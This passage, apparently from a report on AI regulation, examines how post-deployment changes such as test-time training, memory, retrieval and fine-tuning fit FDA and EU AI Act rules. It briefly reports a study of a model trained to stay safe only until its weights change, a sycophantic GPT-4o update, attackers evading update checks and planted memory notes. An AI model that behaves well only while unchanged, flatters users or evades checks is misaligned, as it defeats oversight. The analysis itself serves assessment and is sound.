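Testing the stored weights thoroughly doesn't solve the problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) deliberately trained a small Llama model to behave safely only until its weights changed, and one gradient step on harmless data then made it much less safe. This shows that good answers from W don't guarantee good answers from W_d, though it's no reason to expect ordinary models to be this fragile.

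There appear to be no comparable published safety tests of SEAL or of fast-weight models such as Titans. This matters less for fast-weight models, because the usual safety tests would also cover their weight updates.

### Does any product use it?

There is no firm public evidence that any widely used product changes its model's weights while answering. Antonelli and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no provider offered a dedicated service for test-time training, and that researchers used fine-tuning services instead. A provider could still be using the method inside an ordinary chat service, where customers would have no way to see it.

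### With a reset, one function

If the provider did use it, the shop could check the stored file's hash every morning and find it unchanged, although the weights behind each answer had perhaps never existed before. At first sight this makes assessment impossible. But an ordinary model also computes millions of internal numbers that nobody has seen before, and assessors accept this because the rule for computing them is fixed. The same reasoning works here. Let U be the update rule:

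> W_d = U(W, d)
>
> y ~ F(U(W, d), s, r, m, t, g, u)

If W and U are fixed and *d* comes only from the current input, then the same input always gives the same distribution of answers. The assessor can treat the model and the update rule as one function and test it on a sample of inputs, as with any other model. The assessment then covers both W and U, and U includes the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of weights to update. Qwen3-8B's results suggest that the assessor would need to run new tests even if the number of steps only changed from one to five.

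This depends on the software restoring everything the update changed, including normalisation statistics and any running averages in the training software. A hash of the weights after each answer can confirm most of the reset. The update must also exclude other people's data. Tent trains on whole batches, so if a provider batched several customers' requests, one customer's message could alter another customer's answer.

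A provider can also check individual updates. Antonelli and colleagues measured whether an update made a private list of harmful answers more probable. In their tests on four models, the check caught every harmful training set and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones, though they expect that an attacker who knew about it could evade it. Keeping the temporary weights for later investigation is harder because of the storage required. At 35 MB per adapter, 10,000 answers a day would add 350 GB daily, so the shop might ask the provider to keep only the adapters used for answers that led to refunds.

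### Without a reset, a history

If the system keeps each change, the next answer starts from different weights:

> W_(n+1) = U(W_n, d_n)

The answer then depends on every earlier input as well as the current one, which makes this online learning. Testing single messages on a fresh copy would miss what Press and colleagues found, so the assessor has to run long streams of inputs, including streams with an uneven mix.

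Periodic resets are an intermediate case. With a reset every 1,000 steps and 64 images per step, an answer can depend on up to 64,000 earlier images. The assessor can still treat the system as one function, but its input is everything since the last reset. Tests should cover the end of the interval, when the weights have had the most time to drift.

Fast weights normally last for one conversation. If the shop's assistant saved them for a shopper's next visit, they would become a persistent memory that staff couldn't read, unlike the notes from April. Staff could still test it as they test the notes, by comparing that shopper's version of the assistant with a reset copy.

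## How do regulators define locked and adaptive systems?

Medical regulation has a rough counterpart to the difference between a system that restores its weights after each answer and one that keeps its changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency expects the device to stay largely unchanged in use, and that a manufacturer generally has to apply again if the device needs changes after it goes on sale. This works well for a hip implant but is awkward for software that could improve with every new patient's data.

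### The FDA's 2019 definitions

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms. It has no legal force, but people in the field still use its terms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. The FDA's examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process with two stages. It first learns, for example from new cases in its training data, and the update happens when the new version goes into use.

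Suppose a program scores photographs of moles and flags any score above 0.5. If the program is locked, a photograph that scores 0.48 on Monday also scores 0.48 on Friday. The manufacturer might later release a retrained version that gives the same photograph 0.53, but both versions are locked. If the program instead retrains itself every night on the clinic's confirmed diagnoses, it is adaptive. The FDA describes a spectrum between these cases and notes that manufacturers may update locked algorithms by hand.

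### Applying the definition to a language model

The FDA calls a system "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. A mole classifier usually meets both conditions or neither, but a language model with random sampling can meet only the second. The refund assistant from the first section has frozen weights but can take different steps on identical messages, so it isn't locked. It also isn't adaptive, because it doesn't learn from its customers. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling but still doesn't guarantee identical answers on ordinary servers.

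The definition works better if it compares probabilities instead of single results. If A and B are two dates, x the input and y the output, the two versions are:

> Strict: y_A = y_B for the same x
>
> For sampled output: P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x)

Under the second version, the refund assistant is locked if its chance of denying a given refund is 1.9% in both January and June. An assessor who repeats the message 1,000 times in June should see about 19 denials. Seeing 40 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

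When the index changes, whether the system is locked depends on what counts as the input. In the earlier example, the answer about opened headphones went from no to yes after staff uploaded an old ticket. If the input is everything the model receives, the new passages changed the input, and the model is still locked. If the input is only the customer's question, the assistant gave different results for the same input, so it is not locked. It isn't clearly adaptive either, because the change came from a staff upload rather than a learning process. The second reading is more useful for safety, because customers don't choose the passages and usually can't see that they have changed.

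Test-time training with a full reset fits the FDA's definition of locked if the decoder is also fixed, because nothing carries over to the next answer. A persistent memory changes with use, so a system that has one could count as adaptive. Osmond and Jego would object that no learning has taken place, since the parameters are the same, but the FDA's definition of adaptive refers to behaviour, not parameters. If the software writes and selects notes by a fixed procedure, that procedure can reasonably be called a defined learning process.

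### Predetermined change control plans

The 2019 paper also introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer describes future changes and has the FDA authorise them together with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022, although Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, notes that manufacturers could already include such plans in their applications. The agency's current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers devices with AI software. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, date its release to Monday 18 August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them in detail:

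1. The Description of Modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the changed device should perform.
2. The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

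For example, a manufacturer of X-ray software might plan to retrain its model once a year and to support scanners from a third company. Its protocol could require at least 90% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software catches) and 85% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), measured at hospitals that supplied no training data. The manufacturer could then release a retrained model that reached 92% sensitivity and 86% specificity without applying again, but under the plan it could not release one that reached 92% and 83%, even if that model made fewer mistakes in total than the current one.

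The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. The 2019 paper discussed larger changes, such as extending software from adults to children or from one kind of cancer to another. The later guidance is more cautious. It allows certain changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for), but the FDA believes most would be hard to judge in advance.

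The plan must also say whether each change is manual or automatic. A manual change involves a person who acts, reviews or decides, whereas software makes an automatic change by itself. The FDA calls automatic changes to the model "continuous learning". It is willing to consider plans for them, but it acknowledges that they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may do.

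Changes can also be global, meaning the same on every device, or local, meaning adapted to a particular hospital or patient. A plan for local changes should explain which local conditions justify them. Local changes are harder to assess because a manufacturer that adapts its software separately for 200 hospitals has 200 versions, and good results at one hospital are only weak evidence about the others. Both manual and automatic changes can be global or local. For example, an engineer might recalibrate the software at one hospital each year, while another product might retrain itself every night and send the same update everywhere.

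The plan should also include how often updates are expected. The FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'". At the other extreme, a device adapts continuously to new data during use.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review, so the plan has its own version number. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

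Companies bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan for future changes, the company must compare its new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application. This prevents updates that the FDA hasn't individually reviewed from becoming the standard for other companies' products.

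*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a manufacturer retrained a locked device under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original version. The device, Fibresolve, is software that helps to diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The fixed targets guard against the slow decline that Cursor's version-by-version checks could miss, and the subgroup comparison can catch a drop in performance for a small group of patients that an overall target would hide.

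Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* on 6 August 2026. It has the same three parts under slightly different names, and it also distinguishes automatic from manual changes and global from local ones. IMDRF advises manufacturers to assess changes together as well as individually, which is good advice given how badly separately audited adapters interfered with one another. The document is not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

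### How many devices use a plan?

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted how many of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 did, or 5.4%. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

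| Element of the plan | Share of the 43 that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Since the study is about public reporting, a plan may include elements that are missing from the public documents. But hospitals have to rely on those documents, and for about a quarter of these devices they can't find out from them how they will learn of an update. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified.

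There is no clear public evidence that any authorised device learns continuously. When the FDA issued its December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026 and describes marketed devices as "generally locked", which allows for exceptions. Eglovitch doesn't report how many of the 43 plans allow automatic changes. Fibresolve's update was a retrained and retested release, not continuous learning.

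A locked device can still perform worse if its patient population changes. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this decline, because a gradual decline isn't a reportable event. A change control plan therefore doesn't replace monitoring a device after sale.

### Changes to high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers both locked and adaptive systems. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system with frozen weights can qualify if it meets the rest of the definition. Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The definition doesn't determine when either kind of system needs a new assessment.

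For high-risk systems, that depends on whether there has been a substantial modification. High-risk systems include certain safety components of products, along with systems for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The shop's refund assistant is probably not one of them. Article 3(23) sets out a test that, in outline, looks like this:

> substantial modification = the initial assessment did not foresee or plan the change
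>
> AND (the change affects compliance OR it modifies the assessed purpose)

After a substantial modification, a system needs a new conformity assessment, and if another company made the change, that company becomes the provider. The new assessment may take less work than the first. CERRE cites the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change does not affect.

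Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. Writing "the model may learn from users" in the documentation should therefore not be enough.

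The recital's wording differs from that of the articles. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while the recital covers one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A provider that doesn't know whether a change affects compliance would need a new assessment under the recital's wording, but under the article's it could argue that nobody has shown an effect. The recital also describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an assistant that saves rules for itself in a memory while its weights stay the same. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles.

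The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define changes in advance. Without a technique for bounding the effects of fine-tuning, a provider would struggle to defend a promise about the effect of each future update. It can more plausibly promise to test each update and reject any that falls outside a limit. Suppose a recruitment system shortlists men and women at rates one percentage point apart, and the provider sets a limit of three points. Three successive updates widen the gap to 1.9, 2.8 and then 3.7 points. The provider must reject the third update, even though each one added only 0.9 points.

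A system that learns from every interaction does not pause between updates for such a test. The provider could check the live system every hour and restore an earlier copy when it crosses the limit, but some applicants would already have received decisions from the faulty version. Whether an assessor should accept this depends on how much harm the faulty version could do in an hour.

### Four changes to a recruitment system

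CERRE's June 2026 paper offers four useful test cases about a retailer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system. The system's vendor has had it assessed for entry-level retail jobs. In each case, the retailer or the vendor changes something, and the paper presents the result as ambiguous.

In one variant, the retailer starts using the system for every job it advertises. The software is the same, but the assessment was for entry-level retail jobs, and a model that ranks shop assistants well may be poor at ranking accountants. On a literal reading of the Act, this is a substantial modification because it changes the assessed purpose. The other view is that it is not, because both uses are recruitment, which the Act lists as a single use. CERRE regards how far a purpose can expand within one listed use as an open question. The literal reading is safer for applicants, because nobody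 has tested the system on the new jobs.

In another example, the retailer's staff periodically retrain the model on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift its performance for different demographic groups. If the vendor planned and assessed this retraining and the results stay within the vendor's limits, there is no substantial modification. If the retailer introduced the retraining later, a shift in fairness could affect compliance and make the retailer the provider. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if staff start its retraining by hand. This may not matter much, because the general definition of substantial modification already excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

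How to classify the earlier variant with new scoring weights and a lower cut-off depends on what the vendor tested. The vendor supplied the settings page, so it clearly expected customers to change the settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. Suppose it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 and the retailer chooses 50. The page allows this, but the vendor has no evidence of how the system treats applicants at that cut-off. Vendors can avoid disputes over such changes by restricting the page to values within the tested range.

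In the remaining variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy. This is the strongest case for a new assessment. The exception for learning fits poorly, since the old model didn't learn anything. The vendor could argue that it had planned for upgrades and specified the tests that any new model must pass. But it could hardly have assessed a model that did not yet exist, and a replacement may behave differently in ways that the tests don't cover. (Other rules govern the general-purpose model itself.)

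CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for the vendor, because a broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess. It recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications. The corporate supporters of its series, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, have an interest in a narrow definition of the term, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content. As a safeguard, CERRE also suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This check would create work for such companies.

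Vendors also need to know when a test becomes a release. A recruitment vendor might run an A/B test, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. CERRE notes that such a test might count either as development or as use of a modified system, which could require a new assessment. Article 60 lets vendors test high-risk systems in real conditions, subject to a plan, registration, oversight and informed consent. A vendor that quietly sends a tenth of applications to a new model would have trouble meeting those conditions.

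### Dates and guidelines

The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which reached political agreement in May 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

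The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification. These were still forthcoming when CERRE published its paper in June, although draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had appeared. CERRE would like the modification guidelines to list changes that do and do not qualify as substantial. The Commission could adapt the worked examples and flowchart for software changes in existing EU guidance on medical devices.

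The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, refers to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, and its draft guidance distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones partly by whether an update opens new ways to attack the product, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. Aviation has been stricter in practice, keeping aircraft software frozen.

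### Where memory and retrieval fit

The FDA and the EU did not write their definitions around the seven forms of change, so the table gives the most plausible reading of each. The last column assumes a high-risk system.

| Form of change | FDA's 2019 terms | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online weight updates | Adaptive | Possible, as an automatic change with boundaries | Exempt within limits that the provider assessed in advance |
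| Periodic retraining | Locked between releases | Yes, if the plan specifies the retraining and tests | Not substantial if planned and within limits |
| Adapter swap | Locked between swaps | Possible, if the plan specifies the adapter and its tests | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose |
| Index update | Depends on whether "input" includes retrieved text | Possible for a planned kind of data; unclear for single documents | Same test as for an adapter, but hard to apply to single documents |
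| Persistent memory | Arguably adaptive | Unclear; most like an automatic, local change | Unclear whether the exception for learning applies |
| Test-time training with a reset | Locked, if the decoder is fixed | Not for each answer; possibly for a new update rule | Ordinary operation, if the assessment included the update rule |
| In-context learning | Locked, if the input includes the whole conversation | Not normally needed | Ordinary use, if the assessment covered such inputs |

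The definitions work best for changes that come as separate releases, such as a retrained model or a new adapter. The company decides to make each change, can test it first, and can compare it with a plan. Retrieval indexes and memories usually change in much smaller steps. A hospital assistant might take in 50 new documents a day, and no single document would seem to require a new application to the FDA. After a year, it would have 18,250 documents that were not there when the agency reviewed it. The periodic check that CERRE suggests would help here, but it is only a proposal and applies only to the EU.

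Memory raises a further problem because nobody at the company writes the notes. Suppose the retailer's recruitment system remembers which applicants managers chose to interview. After several months its notes include "managers prefer candidates from the local university", and it begins to rank those candidates higher. If this disadvantages some groups, it may affect compliance with the Act, even though the weights are the same and nobody released an update. Even if the vendor declared the memory feature in the initial assessment, it did not foresee this preference. If it tested the system only with an empty memory, it also never assessed how the notes might affect the system.

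Either side could benefit from calling memory "learning". On Osmond and Jego's narrow view, the system has not learned, so the vendor can't use the exception for systems that continue to learn and has to show that it foresaw or planned the change. On the broader reading of the recital, the vendor can use the exception, but only for changes it determined and assessed beforehand. Either way, the vendor needs evidence of how the system behaves with notes in its memory, such as a comparison of its shortlists with the memory full and empty.

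The draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act implies a different test, which is whether a change creates a new way to cause harm. Switching on a memory feature does, because an outsider can then plant a false note. Connecting an index to the open web does too. Under this test, an assessment would cover the addition of the feature and the filters that limit what it can store. Each later note or document would matter only if it fell outside those limits.

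## When does a modified general-purpose model become a new model in law?

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same weights can rank job applicants, write code and handle refunds. The Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of these models. Recital 97 says companies may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models", but the Act doesn't explain when a modified model counts as new.

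The fullest official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Its provider must then meet further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

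### One developer, one model

Developers compress models, merge their weights and train smaller models on the output of larger ones, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission avoids this problem by defining a model's lifecycle broadly. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities, and includes anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release.

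If all versions of GPT-4o, including the sycophantic one of April 2025, came from one pre-training run, for example, they would legally be a single model. A legal "model" can therefore include many snapshots that behave differently, but the evidence in a safety report usually comes from one or two of them.

The Commission's draft was stricter than the final version. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final version applies the compute threshold for new models only to companies other than the original provider.

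Under the final rule, a provider still has duties for as long as the model lasts. It must keep the technical documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. But the rule does help providers with deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this to their whole lifecycle. A company that updates a 2024 model in 2026 therefore keeps the later deadline, while a competitor that releases a newly pre-trained model in 2026 must comply immediately.

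### When another company makes the change

A company that modifies someone else's model is a downstream modifier. The Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer a numerical sign of this:

> compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

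Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. It has to document what it changed, summarise its new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

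If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. This substitute is often stricter. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold is 10²⁶, while the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 30 times lower. A provider's largest customers can therefore face a stricter test if it keeps its training compute secret.

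It can also be unclear who made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, because the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. The shop's contractor would clearly be a downstream modifier if it trained an adapter for an open model on its own computers. If the contractor used the developer's service, the developer might count as the modifier, and the adapter would then be part of the original model's lifecycle.

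### Why the two get different rules

If a developer gives its own model extra training worth 40% of the original compute, it is legally still the same model. If a customer does the same training, the customer becomes the provider of a new model, even if the resulting weights are identical.

The difference makes sense as a way to allocate responsibility, though it makes little sense as a judgement about the models. The original developer already has duties for the model, so calling each update "new" would mostly add paperwork. When a customer modifies the model, the label determines whether anyone has to document the change. The Commission argues that a modification this large will probably have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and that the original provider can't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk.

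That argument implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This is doubtful, because Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to bound those effects in advance. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that downstream developers can improve a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective.

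### How far below the line is an ordinary fine-tune?

For many language models, a standard formula gives the approximate training compute:

> C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how the weights should change.

For example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The shop's contractor then fine-tunes it on 20,000 support tickets of about 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total.

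> Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³
>
> One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
>
> Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷
>
> Threshold ÷ fine-tuning = 500,000

The contractor could repeat this fine-tune 499,999 times without crossing the threshold. Training an adapter takes somewhat less compute than changing all the weights, so it would fall even further below the threshold. Even the substitute threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 69,000 times the compute used for this fine-tune.

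The number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test compares amounts of data. The contractor would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold is also relative, so a company could use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ to train and stay below one third. Yet a company that trained a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth as much compute, would be the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a company could exceed the limit by modifying a large model with an amount of data that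 would be allowed with a small one.

It's less clear how to count a series of modifications. If four companies in turn each add training worth 10% of the original compute, the additions total 40%, but no single company has used more than a third of the original compute.

### What compute leaves out

As the fine-tuning studies showed, training on a few thousand examples can make a model much less safe, so compute is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that also got a material change in capabilities quickly, by fine-tuning open models on fairly small datasets with far less than a third of the original training compute.

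One problem with a compute threshold is that the effect of compute depends on what the training is for. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A threshold high enough to detect a major new skill could therefore miss the removal of something the model's safety depended on. The training method also matters, since low-rank adapters can achieve a given change with less compute than full fine-tuning. Some changes to the weights need no training, so there is no training compute to compare with the threshold. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and it can affect behaviour.

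The Commission knows that compute is an imperfect proxy but chose it for practical reasons. A modifier can calculate the figure before training starts, without running tests or choosing benchmarks. Companies and regulators can check each other's estimates, and the guidelines accept a 30% margin of error. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model can see immediately that they are below the threshold. A behavioural test would measure what matters more directly, but thousands of small companies would have to pay for it, and they could dispute every result.

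A third option is to classify modifications by type. Endal and colleagues describe a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that counts fine-tuning, distillation and changes to a model's core architecture as substantial, but generally not a new temperature setting or retrieval index. The contractor's adapter would count as substantial. So would a fine-tune that only taught the assistant to sign its messages with the shop's name, unless someone checked whether the risk had changed.

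The one-third test is only indicative, so a small fine-tune that greatly increased systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider under the general rule about significant change. Endal and colleagues suggest two approaches for modifiers. The more cautious one is to document every modification, even when the law may not require it. The other is to assume that the duties apply only if the modification crosses the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk. This is less work, but the company may have to defend its judgement later.

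### Has the test changed since 2025?

There is no clear public evidence that the Commission has revised the one-third test. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, because the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that the Commission planned to review compute thresholds that year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The review was part of the plan for secondary legislation, so it probably concerns the 10²⁵ figure in the Act. The one-third test appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw by itself. The Commission expects more modifiers to meet that test as companies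 spend more compute on modifications, and it has left open the possibility of changing its approach as technology and the market develop.

### Measuring behaviour instead

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure directly how much a modification has changed a model.

The first compares capability profiles. An evaluator gives the model tasks of increasing difficulty in four cognitive domains and works out a level for each. The distance between the original model, *o*, and the altered one, *a*, is the sum of the differences:

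> d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

If one update raises the first level by 0.4 and the next raises the second level by 0.4, the model is 0.8 away from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which would still be 0.4, because the sum can reveal a series of small changes. The sum works less well when a later update reverses an earlier one.

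The second measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement), compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

> CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same scores would agree by chance. A CAPA of 0 means the two models agree as often as expected, and a negative value means they agree less often. A CAPA of 1 means they always choose the same option with complete confidence.

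The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the original model gets 70 right. One modified version also gets 70 right, with the same share correct at every level of difficulty, but many of its correct answers are to different questions. Both models are right on 49 questions and choose the same wrong option on 3, so they agree on 52 of the 100. Chance predicts this much agreement:

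> 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.52

CAPA is therefore 0, although the capability distance is also 0.

In a separate case, the original model gets all 70 of the easier questions right and fails the rest. The test has only five questions at the next level of difficulty. A modified version gets those five right and gives the same answers as the original, right or wrong, on the other 95. Its capability in that domain has risen a whole level, but CAPA is (0.95 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.89.

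| Modified version | Correct before | Correct after | Capability distance | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score from different answers | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answers, plus five harder ones | 70 | 75 | 1 | 0.89 |

A regulator who relied on capability distance might call only the second version a new model, while one who relied on CAPA might call only the first version new.

These examples use a simple version of CAPA that counts only the option each model chooses. The full version uses the probability a model gives to every option, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose an unmodified model gives a probability of 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator who called any model with a CAPA below 0.5 "new" would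 therefore classify the unmodified model as new. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the evaluator has to compare the original with itself first and judge the modified model against that result.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models, because these models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can do. CAPA depends more on the choice of questions, and covering every kind of task would take too many to be practical. But capability profiles miss changes in a model's propensities, such as its honesty, which is a serious weakness for safety. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this for future work. CAPA could detect some of these changes if the questions were about honesty and privacy, but its usual form needs multiple-choice questions, whereas the assistant would probably disclose an address in an ordinary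 conversation.

They set no threshold for either measure, but they describe experiments that could combine behavioural tests with the convenience of measuring compute. Researchers would take a common method, such as training LoRA adapters, vary the amount of data and compute, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If either quantity predicted the change well, a regulator could use it to set a threshold for that method, and most companies would not need to run the tests. In its guidelines, the Commission gives no such evidence for the one-third threshold and justifies it by the change it expects from that much compute.

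### When the provider must assess the model again

Since a provider's own updates never create a new model, its duty to reassess can't depend on whether the model is legally new. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission expects assessment to continue throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a retrained version to hundreds of millions of users would plausibly be a key decision. If so, an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 would need a thorough assessment before release, even though the model was legally the same.

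Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model and how they assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, although the number of models above 10²⁵ operations may reach the hundreds within a few years.

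The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

None of this gives the shop a new assessment of its assistant. If the contractor trained the adapter itself, the developer isn't responsible for it as an update, and the contractor used 500,000 times less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider. The refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system either. Unless the adapter significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to test whether it made the assistant more likely to disclose a customer's address.

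## Which safety arguments survive which changes?

If the law doesn't require anyone to test the adapter, the shop has to work out for itself how much of the January report still holds in June. That depends on what changed, and also on why the report expected no harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible reasons into types, three of which apply here:

- Inability: the system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
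- Control: the system might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards outside the model would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

They compare the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. He may be an infant, he may be in jail, or he may simply not steal. (A fourth type, deference, relies on the word of a credible AI adviser.)

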